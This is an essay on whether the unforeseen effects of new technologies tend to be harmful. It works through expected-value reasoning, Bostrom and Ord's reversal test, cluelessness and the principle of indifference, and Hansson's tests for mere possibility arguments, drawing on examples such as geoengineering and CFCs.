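# Whether the unforeseen consequences of technological change are more likely to be harmful

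## What counts as an unforeseen effect, and what would it mean for such effects to be mostly harmful?

People often oppose a new technology because nobody can foresee all of its effects. When Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many of the anxious questions that followed were about ethics. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology*, Tim Healy asked separately where cloning would lead, and answered that we don't know. People now have the same worry about solar geoengineering, a group of hypothetical technologies for cooling the Earth by reducing the sunlight that reaches it. In January 2022 a coalition of more than 60 climate scientists and governance scholars called for an international agreement not to use it (Institute of Development Studies, *Scientists call for International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, 2022). Frank Biermann,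 who led the call, gave one reason in Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*: the risks "are poorly understood and can never be fully known". The open letter for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement lists this first among three concerns.

The word "never" matters. If the complaint were only that scientists understand the risks poorly, more research might answer it. No amount of research could answer the complaint that some effects will always escape notice, and that complaint applies to every technology there is. Healy thinks that all change involves unanticipated consequences. So anyone who wants to refuse one technology on this ground, while accepting others, seems to need something more. One way of filling the gap is this:

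1. The technology will have effects that nobody has considered.
2. Effects that nobody has considered are more likely to be harmful than beneficial.
3. The harm to expect from them is greater than the good that people can foresee from the technology.
4. So society should refuse the technology.

The first premise is easy to accept. Objectors seldom state the second, and some would deny relying on it. A milder version of the objection calls for more caution rather than refusal. The Guardian's *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025), for example, argues this on the grounds that technology always creates new problems even as it solves others.

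The argument compares unforeseen effects with two things. The first is the technology's *foreseen net value*, written K from here on, which is the benefits minus the harms that people considered in advance. A technology with a large K can have many unpleasant surprises and still be beneficial overall. The second is the *status quo*, meaning whatever happens if society refuses the technology. Conditions would still change, because nature changes without human help, as Healy points out, and refusal has unforeseen effects of its own. He asks whether a government that did nothing about cloning might do worse than one that acted. For the purposes of the decision, an unforeseen effect is therefore harmful only if it leaves people worse off than refusal would have left them.

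### Unforeseen, unintended, and known to be possible

An *unforeseen effect*, or surprise, is an effect that people did not consider when they made the decision. The standard example is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer. CFCs were fairly inert under ordinary conditions and less hazardous in conventional ways than the substances they replaced. *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency's conclusions from historical case studies of hazards, says that nobody had recognized even the possibility of an ozone hole until 1974, when scientists proposed how the ozone layer might thin.

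An *unintended effect* is one that nobody aimed at, though many people may have foreseen it. Clinton Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor doesn't want the patient to be drowsy but expects it, and advises the patient not to drive. Every unforeseen effect is unintended, since nobody can aim at what they have not thought of, but some unintended effects, such as this drowsiness, are foreseen.

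Healy's example is a nuclear power plant on the coast. The plant warms the sea around it. This is a *side effect* in the everyday sense, an unwanted result of normal operation that the engineers know about before they build. (The encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* instead defines side effects as unanticipated, which would exclude most of those listed on a medicine leaflet.) The plant might also explode. That is improbable, but the designers have considered it, so it is a *known risk*. Healy then gives two examples of unanticipated consequences. The warmed water might give rise to a new predatory fish that destroys the existing species, or the operators might discover procedures that make nuclear power safer. He does not suggest that either kind is more common.

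Economists and regulators make a similar distinction in different terms. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under *uncertainty*, a term that Wagner and Zeckhauser's *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* traces to the economist Frank Knight, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they cannot even list the outcomes. Unforeseen effects fall under ignorance. The geoengineering letter mixes these categories. Its signatories mention uncertain effects on weather patterns and agriculture, but an effect they can name is not unforeseen, even if its size is uncertain. Only part of what the letter says "can never be fully known" is unforeseen in the strict sense.

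The strict sense also leaves some things unclear, including whose foresight counts. The European Environment Agency separates "institutional ignorance", where somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers don't, from "societal ignorance", where nobody has it. In the 1960s a British expert body, the Swann Committee, anticipated many of the problems that later came from feeding antimicrobial drugs to livestock. Those problems might still have surprised a regulator who had never read its report, but that would have been institutional ignorance. Most of the agency's case studies include some institutional ignorance, which better communication can cure. The geoengineering objection, however, needs ignorance that no inquiry would remove before the decision.

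The definition also has to settle how precisely an effect must be described to count as foreseen. If the planners had written "possible changes to marine life" in their assessment and the fish then appeared, it is unclear whether they foresaw it. Depending on how precise the description must be, people could claim to have foreseen almost anything or almost nothing. A workable test is whether anyone had the effect in mind clearly enough to give it some weight in the decision. Anyone who tallies past surprises will still have to make judgement calls about borderline cases.

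### Merton's account of why surprises happen

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic explanation of unforeseen effects in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", published in 1936. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, Merton found five sources. The first two, ignorance and error, are the most pervasive. The third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants a result so badly that they choose to ignore the action's other effects.

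The fourth source is basic values. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which produces wealth that then erodes the ethic. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction, where a public forecast changes what people do and so fails to come true. Econlib's example is the twentieth-century warning that population growth would bring mass starvation. The warning helped spur research that raised farm yields and made such a famine unlikely.

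This list doesn't settle whether unforeseen effects are more often harmful or beneficial. Ignorance can hide benefits as easily as harms, and the failed forecast of famine is a surprise almost everyone would welcome. Only the immediacy of interest is clearly more likely to produce harmful surprises, because a person who badly wants a project to go ahead has a motive to overlook its harms but not its extra benefits. But Econlib reasonably distinguishes this willful ignorance from the true kind, since people could usually have seen what they look away from, and often did see it.

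Later explanations have the same gap. Healy borrows from Dietrich Dörner four features that stop anyone from fully understanding a real system: it has many interlocking parts, it changes on its own, some of it is hidden, and people's model of it may be wrong. *Is Technology our Enemy?*, a Bocconi University essay on the site of a research institute in Milan, adds that many inventions work before anyone understands why, so unexpected consequences are likely. These points give good reason to expect many surprises, but they would be just as true if most of the surprises were pleasant.

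According to Healy, Merton also warned that it is hard to tell how far a given consequence is due to a given action. When a central bank changes interest rates and inflation then moves, the rate change is only one of many causes. Likewise, a harm or benefit that appears after a technology is introduced may have other causes.

### Why "unintended consequences" sounds like bad news

The theory doesn't assume that unintended consequences are good or bad, but people who hear that a policy had them usually expect bad ones. Abigail Faust's *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (2025) traces how the phrase acquired this meaning in American politics. Social theorists at first associated the idea with Adam Smith's "invisible hand", his image for how people who seek only their own gain serve the public interest without intending to. Over time the phrase merged with what the economist Albert Hirschman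 named the *perversity thesis*, the claim that attempts to improve society worsen the problems they are meant to fix.

Faust searched the records of the US Congress and found the expression "unintended consequences" in fewer than a hundred public statements per Congress up to the 1990s, and in more than a thousand in each of the two Congresses that sat from 2007 to 2010. Both parties used it, though conservatives and business representatives opposing progressive reforms seem to have used it most consistently. Speakers, she notes, would name the consequence they had in mind, such as job losses from a higher minimum wage, and call it obvious, but an effect they could predict is not unforeseen in any useful sense.

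Her findings concern legislation and shouldn't be applied directly to machines and chemicals, but debates about technology use the same vocabulary. People may also overlook good surprises because they call them something else. The European Environment Agency remarks that scientists do research partly in anticipation of positive surprises, which people call "discoveries". Someone who tries to recall the unintended consequences of past technologies will probably think of ozone holes well before discoveries, so the examples that come to mind most easily are weak evidence of what proportion were harmful.

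Hirschman replied to the perversity thesis that a policy may have no perverse results, perverse results too small to cancel the good ones, or results even better than its designers hoped. Faust agrees that harmful unintended consequences sometimes outweigh the intended benefits, and she wants critics to show this case by case. That is fair when a critic has a particular effect in mind, but a critic who objects to effects that nobody can name has no particular case to show and must argue from how unforeseen effects generally turn out.

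### Three things that "more likely to be harmful" can mean

The Bocconi essay claims that unexpected consequences are probably negative in most cases, though not always. This claim is about frequency, but "more likely to be harmful" can also mean either of two other claims that are easily confused with it.

- *Most surprises are bad.* If one counted them, the harmful ones would outnumber the beneficial ones.
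- *Surprises are bad on average.* If one added up their value, harms counting as negative, the total would fall below zero.
- *The worst surprises are bad.* Read literally this is close to a truism. The version with some content is that the largest surprises are harms, so that the worst of them do more damage than the best do good.

The second reading uses *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose 80% of surprises do 1 unit of harm (to money, health or whatever matters) and 20% do 10 units of good. The expected value of a surprise is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so surprises are beneficial on average even though most are harmful. Now suppose 95% do 1 unit of good and 5% do 40 units of harm. The expected value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−40) = −1.05, which means surprises do harm on average even though nearly all of them are beneficial.

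| Surprises | Are most bad? | Average value | Is the largest one a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% cost 1, 20% bring 10 | Yes | +1.2 | No |
| 95% bring 1, 5% cost 40 | No | −1.05 | Yes |
| 90% bring 5, 10% cost 40 | No | +0.5 | Yes |
| 90% cost 2, 10% bring 10 | Yes | −0.8 | No |

It also matters whether one counts surprises or technologies. Suppose each technology brings twenty independent surprises. If they follow the first row, where four in five are bad, the surprises do more good than harm overall for about 93% of technologies, because two large benefits are enough to outweigh eighteen small harms. If they follow the second row, where nineteen in twenty are good, the surprises do more harm than good overall for about 64% of technologies, because a single disaster outweighs all the benefits. Someone who lists individual surprises and someone who lists whole technologies could therefore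 both count the same history correctly and report opposite majorities.

A technology can have more unplanned effects than planned ones and still leave people better off. Edward Tenner, the historian who wrote *Why Things Bite Back*, writes in *A World of Unintended Consequences* that unintended consequences tend to outnumber intended ones. Yet he argued on the TED Radio Hour that people shouldn't fear them, since over the long run human ingenuity often finds solutions to the bad ones.

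Single numbers make the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because they assume that every harm and benefit can be measured on one scale. The European Environment Agency denies that there is any credible way to reduce the pros and cons of a choice to one figure, partly because different groups bear them. Where the agency is right, "bad on average" depends on a prior judgement about how to weigh, say, cheaper refrigeration against skin cancer. This limits the second reading, and also the first, because someone still has to decide which effects count as bad.

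Of the three readings, the average bears most directly on whether a technology is worth having, at least for someone who judges choices by expected value. The third matters most to people who give extra weight to catastrophe. They include many supporters of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. The first matters least, though it is the one people tend to assert.

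A *prior* is a belief that someone holds before they have specific evidence about a case. For example, an insurer who knows only a driver's age can estimate how likely that driver is to crash from other drivers of the same age. The *pessimistic prior* is the belief that the unforeseen effects of a change are harmful on average. At the time of the decision, people can have only a prior about unforeseen effects, because an effect they had examined in advance would no longer be unforeseen. A pessimistic prior is not by itself a reason to refuse a change. Twenty surprises worth −1.05 each come to an expected loss of 21, which would leave a technology whose K is 10 with an expected net loss of 11, but one whose K is 50 with an expected net gain of 29.

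## Does refusing a change because its effects are unforeseen require believing that surprises tend to be bad?

It does for someone who compares options by their expected value, as long as the foreseeable benefits exceed the foreseeable harms. This reasoning comes from *The Reversal Test*, in which the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) defended a hypothetical technology, a medically safe and affordable way of making people more intelligent. They asked whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. They granted that nobody can know those consequences, and that even someone who knew them all might be unable to say whether they were good overall. But people are in the same position when they decide to marry or to back a major social reform, and some of those decisions are still wiser than others.

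### The argument from risk

Bostrom and Ord consider an objection they call the "argument from risk". An opponent of enhancement can concede that the present level of human intelligence is probably not the best one and still want to leave it alone, if the possible gains from changing it look small and the possible losses look large. Bostrom and Ord illustrate this with a graph on which a society sits at point A and doesn't know which of two curves it is on. A small step would take it up to B on one curve and down to C on the other, so it may stay at A for fear of C.

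Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty also leaves room for results much better than anybody expected. So uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. They suspect that people skip this comparison because harms are easier to picture than benefits, and because people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

A short derivation makes the condition exact.

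1. If society makes the change, it gets the effects that people foresaw plus the unforeseen effects of changing. If it refuses, it gets the foreseen effects of refusing plus the unforeseen ones.
2. The value of the change over the status quo is the difference between these totals. The foreseen parts leave K, the foreseen net value. The unforeseen parts leave S, which is the unforeseen effect of changing minus the unforeseen effect of not changing. The change is therefore worth K + S.
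3. Nobody knows S in advance. Someone who maximises expected value uses its average, written E[S], and so values the change at K + E[S].
4. That person refuses the change only if K + E[S] is below zero, which means that E[S] must be below −K.

So when K is positive, a pessimistic prior isn't enough for refusal, because E[S] may lie between zero and −K.

Suppose K is 10 and the surprise will be either +100 or −100. At even odds, E[S] is zero and the change is worth 10. If the chance of the bad surprise is 60%, E[S] is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so the change is worth −10 and the person refuses it. If the surprises are instead +30 or −30, with the same 60% chance of a bad one, E[S] is −6 and the change is worth +4. The person now accepts the change, despite being just as pessimistic about the odds.

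More generally, if a surprise has size m in either direction, the chance of a bad one must exceed ½ + K/(2m) before refusal makes sense. With K still at 10:

| Size of the surprise, good or bad | Refuse if the chance of a bad one exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | Never |
| 20 | 75% |
| 30 | 67% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% |

The bottom row is more favourable to objectors than Bostrom and Ord's reply might suggest. If a technology's surprises could be far larger than its foreseen effects, very slight pessimism about them is enough to justify refusal, though very slight optimism is also enough to justify going ahead. With surprises of 1,000, a 51% chance of a bad one makes the change worth −10, and a 49% chance makes it worth +30. I doubt that anyone can estimate the odds of unforeseen effects to within two percentage points, so in such cases the calculation shows what the disagreement is about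 but does little to settle it.

Because E[S] is an average, the objector doesn't have to think that most surprises are bad. But it averages the difference between the unforeseen effects of making the change and those of refusing it, so the objector has to consider both. Suppose K is 10 and the unforeseen effects of making a change average −15. This looks like a reason to refuse. But if the unforeseen effects of refusing average −8, E[S] is only −7 and the change is worth +3. Bostrom and Ord suggest how refusing cognitive enhancement could have bad unforeseen effects. There may be threats to civilization that nobody yet understands and that more intelligent people would notice in time. A society that turned down enhancement would never learn that it had given up this protection.

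The conclusion depends on K being positive. If the foreseen benefits and harms are about equal, even slight pessimism about surprises is enough for refusal, and if the harms are greater, the change is worth making only if good surprises are expected to make up the difference. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) gives an everyday example where K may well be zero or less. He has only ever owned Apple computers and is more than satisfied with them, and a PC might be better in some ways and worse in others, so he sticks with Apple. This is sensible, but he names no foreseen advantage of switching, so the example doesn't show that uncertainty can justify refusal without pessimism when K is positive. His satisfaction also suggests that a PC could disappoint him by more than it could please him, which is a reason to think E[S] is negative.

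### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspected that many people who opposed enhancement had made no such calculation and simply preferred things as they were. They call this preference *status quo bias* when it is irrational. Some of their evidence comes from a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% kept their unreliable service and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. Both groups can't have happened to start with the service that suited most of their members.

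Such results don't show that any particular objection to a technology is biased, so Bostrom and Ord proposed the *reversal test*. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall, and that decreasing it would too, they should explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

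The test relies on the idea of a *local optimum*, a value from which a small move in either direction makes things worse, like the top of a hill. A quantity that can vary over a wide range usually has few of these, so it would be a coincidence if its present value were one. Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, give a similar reason for expecting human traits to be improvable: evolution and social pressure set the levels of these traits without regard to what people value. They add that this doesn't require the levels to be random or useless.

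The President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, came close to applying the test to its own argument. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council expressed many worries about much longer lives, then asked whether, if those worries were sound, society should undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. The council did not want that, but it also denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord regret that it then dropped the subject. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get, and he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome a reduction in that influence.

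People can also pass the reversal test by giving a good reason to keep things as they are. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Bostrom and Ord accept such transition costs as a good reason. They also discuss whether evolution has already tuned some traits, such as heart size relative to the body.

Someone with a strong enough pessimistic prior can also pass the reversal test. Suppose that raising a quantity by one step has a K of +10, that lowering it has a K of −10, and that the surprises from either move average −15. Raising it is then worth −5 and lowering it −25, so staying put is best. This position is coherent, but the argument doesn't depend on the quantity's present level, so it would have worked equally well at any earlier level where the foreseen gains were no larger. The reversal test doesn't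 refute this reasoning, but it does require the person to state and defend the belief that moving in either direction, from any starting point, brings so much more unforeseen harm than staying put.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the *double reversal test*, is meant to deal with risk and transition costs together. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and mildly damages everyone's brain, so everyone takes a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Almost nobody would say that they should add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for enhancing intelligence even if there was never any poison, and that people who decline to add the poison have already taken the risks into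 account.

This seems right for surprises that come from higher intelligence itself. The higher level is as untried when the poison fades as it would have been originally, so anyone who feared it originally should still fear it. But the story leaves out surprises from the therapy, which people have already used for years and which Bostrom and Ord assume to be safe. With many real technologies, the main worry is the means. CFCs, once widely used as refrigerants, damaged the ozone layer, and a thought experiment about whether people would want to give up refrigeration could not have revealed that.

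### The Australopithecus example

Bostrom and Ord also give a reason to expect good surprises from enhancement. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could hardly have foreseen the technological and social gains, and would have been even less able to foresee literature, music or humour, which they lacked the minds to appreciate. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty about the final consequences of enhancement is a strong consideration in its favour.

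The example does show that very large unforeseen benefits are possible, so nobody can assume without argument that a change's unforeseen effects will all be harmful. It also shows why people may underrate a change that gives them new abilities: they may be unable to imagine some of its benefits until they have those abilities.

The example can't show that surprises are good on average. It is a single case, chosen by people who already knew how it turned out and owe their existence to it. Any other species that made a comparable leap and died out as a result would have left no one to cite it as a warning. Intelligence also helps people find new ideas and solve problems, including those it creates. That is a special reason to expect good surprises from it, and it doesn't apply to a new refrigerant. Modern human history includes bad surprises too, and Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the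 prospects of longtermism*, hold that accidental effects are more likely to be harmful because harming is easier than benefiting. Their claim, if true, supplies the premise that the argument from risk lacks.

Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. A society might benefit from a small increase in intelligence but be harmed by a much larger one. The change from Australopithecus to modern humans is about as large as such changes get, so reasoning about small changes lends it little support.

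### Clarke's criticism and the burden of proof

Many philosophers have used the reversal test to accuse their opponents of bias. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that before the test can support this accusation, Bostrom and Ord should modify their account of it and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also argues that they missed a way of meeting this burden and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognize.

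As worded, the test requires an opponent of change to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. Yet Bostrom and Ord allow that the United States might reasonably keep its customary units because of the cost of switching, even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. Someone who gives that reason admits that a better position exists but says it isn't worth the move. It is fairer to ask for a good reason to prefer staying to moving, which is roughly how Nebel understands the test. He also stresses that failing the test is fallible evidence of irrational bias, since a person may have a good reason that they can't put into words.

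On this reading, an objector can meet the burden in more ways than Bostrom and Ord discuss. Nebel defends one of them, the view that it can be rational to favour existing valuable things over equally good or better replacements. A person who holds this view can turn down an improvement without expecting any bad surprises. Another way is to dispute the foreseen benefits. Browne and Clarke (2019), in *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, cite Clarke's earlier article on the lack of evidence that smarter people would be happier. This supports a lower K, and if K falls far enough, the objector needs little or no pessimism about surprises.

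Bostrom and Ord offer the test for any quantity that varies continuously, such as intelligence or lifespan, but many decisions about technology are closer to yes or no. It isn't clear, for example, what the opposite of permitting human cloning would be. Solar geoengineering fits better, because the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth can go up or down. Most people who object to reducing it would also object to increasing it, so the test applies to them. But they can point out that farms and cities have grown up around the present climate, and any shift would disrupt them. Advocates could reply that the climate is already changing, and that holding temperatures steady is the smaller change. At that point the two sides are arguing about the foreseen effects of particular policies, and the charge of bias no longer helps to settle the dispute.

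Some critics think this approach puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, argues that whoever claims a change would be an improvement should show that it makes life better. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*, adds that unwarranted optimism about science and technology may be as strong as the bias in favour of the status quo, and proposes a test for it. Both demands are reasonable. Advocates of a change should show that K is positive, and should expect others to check their figures for wishful thinking. Once they have done so, an opponent who appeals to unforeseen effects has to give some reason for thinking that E[S] is below −K. The fact that there will be unforeseen effects is not such a reason, because changes that turn out well have them too.

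Browne and Clarke describe three replies a conservative can make to the claim that enhancement is worth the risk of backfiring. The conservative can say that backfiring is very likely, that the benefits are smaller than advocates imagine, or that people ought to be averse to risk. Someone who maximises expected value can't appeal to risk aversion. If they also grant that a change's foreseen benefits exceed its foreseen harms, they can refuse the change only by claiming that surprises are bad enough on average to outweigh the difference. Nebel notes that Bostrom and Ord assume a change is at least as good as the status quo whenever its expected gains make up for its expected losses. But anyone who rejects that assumption may be able to refuse a change without believing that surprises tend to be bad.

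## If nobody knows whether surprises run good or bad, do they cancel out?

Many people who worry about unforeseen effects would say only that nobody knows whether such effects are good or bad on average. An advocate of the technology can reply that we then have no more reason to expect bad surprises than good ones. If so, E[S], the average difference between the unforeseen effects of making the change and those of refusing it, is zero, and the decision depends only on K.

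This reply relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Someone who knows only that a friend is about to flip a coin should put the chance of heads at one half.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Philosophers have mostly discussed this reasoning in connection with ordinary actions, whose effects also extend far beyond what anyone can foresee. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays the helper, who then slightly delays other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds is enough to change which child they have, and so everything that child goes on to do. Greaves therefore rejects the idea that an action's effects die away like ripples on a pond.

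She also denies that such effects actually cancel out. She compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forward or back. The average position is zero, but the average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose a technology has a K of 10 and brings 10,000 independent surprises, each worth +1 or −1 at even odds. The surprises will typically produce a net gain or loss of about 80, and the technology will be harmful overall about 46% of the time.

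The advocate needs only the weaker claim that surprises cancel *in expectation*, which Greaves defends for cases like the old lady. Helping her might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. Such paired possibilities add nothing to the expected difference between the two choices, so only the foreseeable effects matter. Likewise, the technology with 10,000 surprises is still worth 10 to someone who maximises expected value.

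### Why ignorance doesn't make the average zero

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are clueless about the consequences of what they do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, his argument is that many actions affect who will exist, and their foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean". Lenman used this to object to consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an action determine whether it is right. He also rejected the principle of indifference, so he could not accept that the unforeseeable consequences cancel out.

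The usual objection to the principle is that its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves imagines someone drawing a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. The chance of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* if they are the *n* separate colours.

Whether surprises cancel out on average depends on which outcomes people treat as equally likely. Suppose average income in a country is 100, and nobody knows whether a technology's unforeseen effects will raise or lower it. If people treat a gain of 50 and a loss of 50 as equally likely, the average change is zero. If they treat doubling and halving as equally likely, income will be either 200 or 50, which averages 125, a gain of 25. Both assumptions look like fair ways to express ignorance.

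Even if good and bad surprises are equally likely, their average effect may not be zero, because one kind may be much larger than the other. An average of zero would require the good and bad surprises to balance once weighted by size, and someone who knows nothing about the surprises has no basis for claiming that they do.

Greaves replies that these puzzles refute only an unrestricted principle. The statistical reasoning behind medical trials commonly starts from a prior that favours no particular answer, and few people would stop following their doctor's advice because of that. Mason (2004) similarly concludes in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning can't do without it. This seems right for the old lady, where the stories come in matching pairs. But many of the reasons for expecting good or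 bad surprises from a new technology have no matching reason on the other side.

### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple cluelessness*. In *complex cluelessness*, we have reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one option would tend to be better, different reasons to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

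Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The standard calculation of its benefits counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and the effects of that on other people could be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't mirror images of each other, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

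Solar geoengineering seems to be a case of this kind. Opponents can argue that reducing sunlight would put the climate into a state nobody has observed, where surprises are likely. Advocates can argue that further warming would do the same. The two arguments concern different physical processes, and there is no accepted way to weigh one against the other.

Greaves explores one way to describe such a state of mind, called *imprecise credences*. A person has many sets of probabilities instead of one, and treats them all as reasonable. Suppose these sets give values of E[S] from −40 to +40. A change with a K of 10 then has an expected value between −30 and +50, so the person can no longer use expected value to judge whether the change is good or bad.

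Taking the midpoint of this range and calling it zero is a mistake, because a range behaves differently from a tie. If two options have exactly equal expected value, any small extra benefit makes one of them better. Here, raising K from 10 to 15 only moves the range to between −25 and +55, so the result could still be negative or positive. People who know that surprises average zero can therefore decide based on K alone, however small it is, while people who have no idea what surprises average can do so only if K outweighs the worst average they consider reasonable, which in this example means K must be more than 40.

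Greaves isn't sure how much this matters, because choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make a judgement without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

People can at least name population growth as a possible effect. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the worry to *unawareness*, where people have not thought of a possibility at all. He proposes a form of expected value that accounts for such possibilities, and argues that the result is usually too imprecise to rank one option above another. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, argues against the claim that effects nobody has thought of cancel out.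 He says that when people discover a new effect, they should revise their beliefs about the effects still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. For example, after scientists found that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, it would have been odd to think about other long-lived chemicals exactly as before.

This reply isn't conclusive on its own. Someone about to toss a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction can reasonably put the chance of heads at one half, even though they will revise that figure after the first few tosses. DiGiovanni's point is stronger against people who have already seen many tosses. Modern societies have long experience of both good and bad surprises, and it would be a coincidence if that evidence balanced exactly. He also suspects that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, because people may be more likely to think of the ones that interest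 them.

DiGiovanni's conclusion is about people who want to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and for all time. He accepts that people can trust their judgement on a smaller scale if they understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar cases. A regulator considering a new refrigerant is somewhere in between. The relevant period is only decades, but experts can miss an important mechanism, as they did with CFCs. The wider argument is still in dispute. In June 2026 Tremlett and Aldred, in *Announcing*, invited essays in reply to DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional one.

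DiGiovanni considers one response, which is to *bracket* the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the others. The decision would then depend on K, as the advocate wants, without any claim that surprises average zero. But the advocate would still need a reason to leave out effects that nobody can weigh.

### Hansson's tests

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a partial reason in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), which examines arguments about future uses of nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. Critics said that nanotechnology should stop because it could lead to devices for controlling people's minds, while enthusiasts said that it should go ahead because it could lead to devices for clearing blocked arteries. Hansson calls these *mere possibility arguments* because they draw a conclusion only from what could happen. People can invent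 any number of them, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war.

Some mere possibility arguments are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. He should stop if someone says it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. Hansson is much less persuaded by the argument that research on tiny drug-carrying devices should stop because they might prove toxic after years of use. The same devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

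He proposes two tests for telling such cases apart:

- *The test of alternative effects.* Could the same action, no less plausibly, have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Flying robots the size of insects might make military attacks easier, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely.
- *The test of alternative causes.* Is a similar result no less plausible without the action? Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. But any useful new technology could create such a gap, including those that would receive the money if nanotechnology did not.

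The tests apply to optimistic arguments too. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, so that possibility is no special reason to fund nanotechnology.

The bare objection that a technology could do harm nobody has thought of fails both tests, because the technology could also do good nobody has thought of, and refusing it could also do unexpected harm. The warning about the pistol passes both, because pulling the trigger has no comparable benefit and putting the pistol down has no comparable danger.

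One objection is that nobody can compare the plausibility of effects that nobody can name. Hansson replies in a note that a mere possibility argument is defeated if people can't tell whether the effect it cites or the opposite effect is more plausible; the two don't have to be shown to be equally likely. The tests therefore stop both sides from drawing conclusions from the mere possibility of a surprise, without assuming that surprises cancel out. Hansson adds that if the two effects are equally important, the opposite effect defeats the case against the action but doesn't provide a case for it. The advocate still has to show that K is positive.

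### Hirschman and Friedman on the burden of proof

Albert Hirschman, who named the perversity thesis, thought its supporters exaggerated how often policies backfire. According to Econlib, he held in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* that deliberate social action has harmful unintended consequences only "occasionally", and that many unintended consequences are obviously welcome. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman replied in *Power without Knowledge* that nobody can call the harms occasional without reliably tallying the successes and failures of policies, and whether anyone can do this was the point in dispute. He also argued that the possibility of welcome surprises doesn't show that they outweigh the unwelcome ones.

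Friedman assumed that nobody knows whether unintended consequences tend to be good or bad, and he argued that this ignorance defeats the case for intervention. He compared a policy that counts on good surprises to one pulled from a hat, "justified not by knowledge, but by hope".

Hirschman may not have needed to prove as much as Friedman demanded. In an essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman describes his book as a study of three claims that recur in reactionary rhetoric, one of which is that interventions backfire. A few welcome surprises are enough to show that backfiring isn't inevitable, but Friedman is right that they don't show a government can safely ignore unforeseen effects.

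But his comparison with a hat is unfair to a policy whose K is positive. Unlike with a policy drawn at random, we have evidence in its favour and rely on hope only for the effects that nobody foresaw. Friedman required more than this. In Econlib's summary, a successful technocracy must know that a solution's costs, including the unanticipated ones, will not exceed its benefits. Nobody can know this about a policy with wide effects, so the requirement would rule out almost all such policies.

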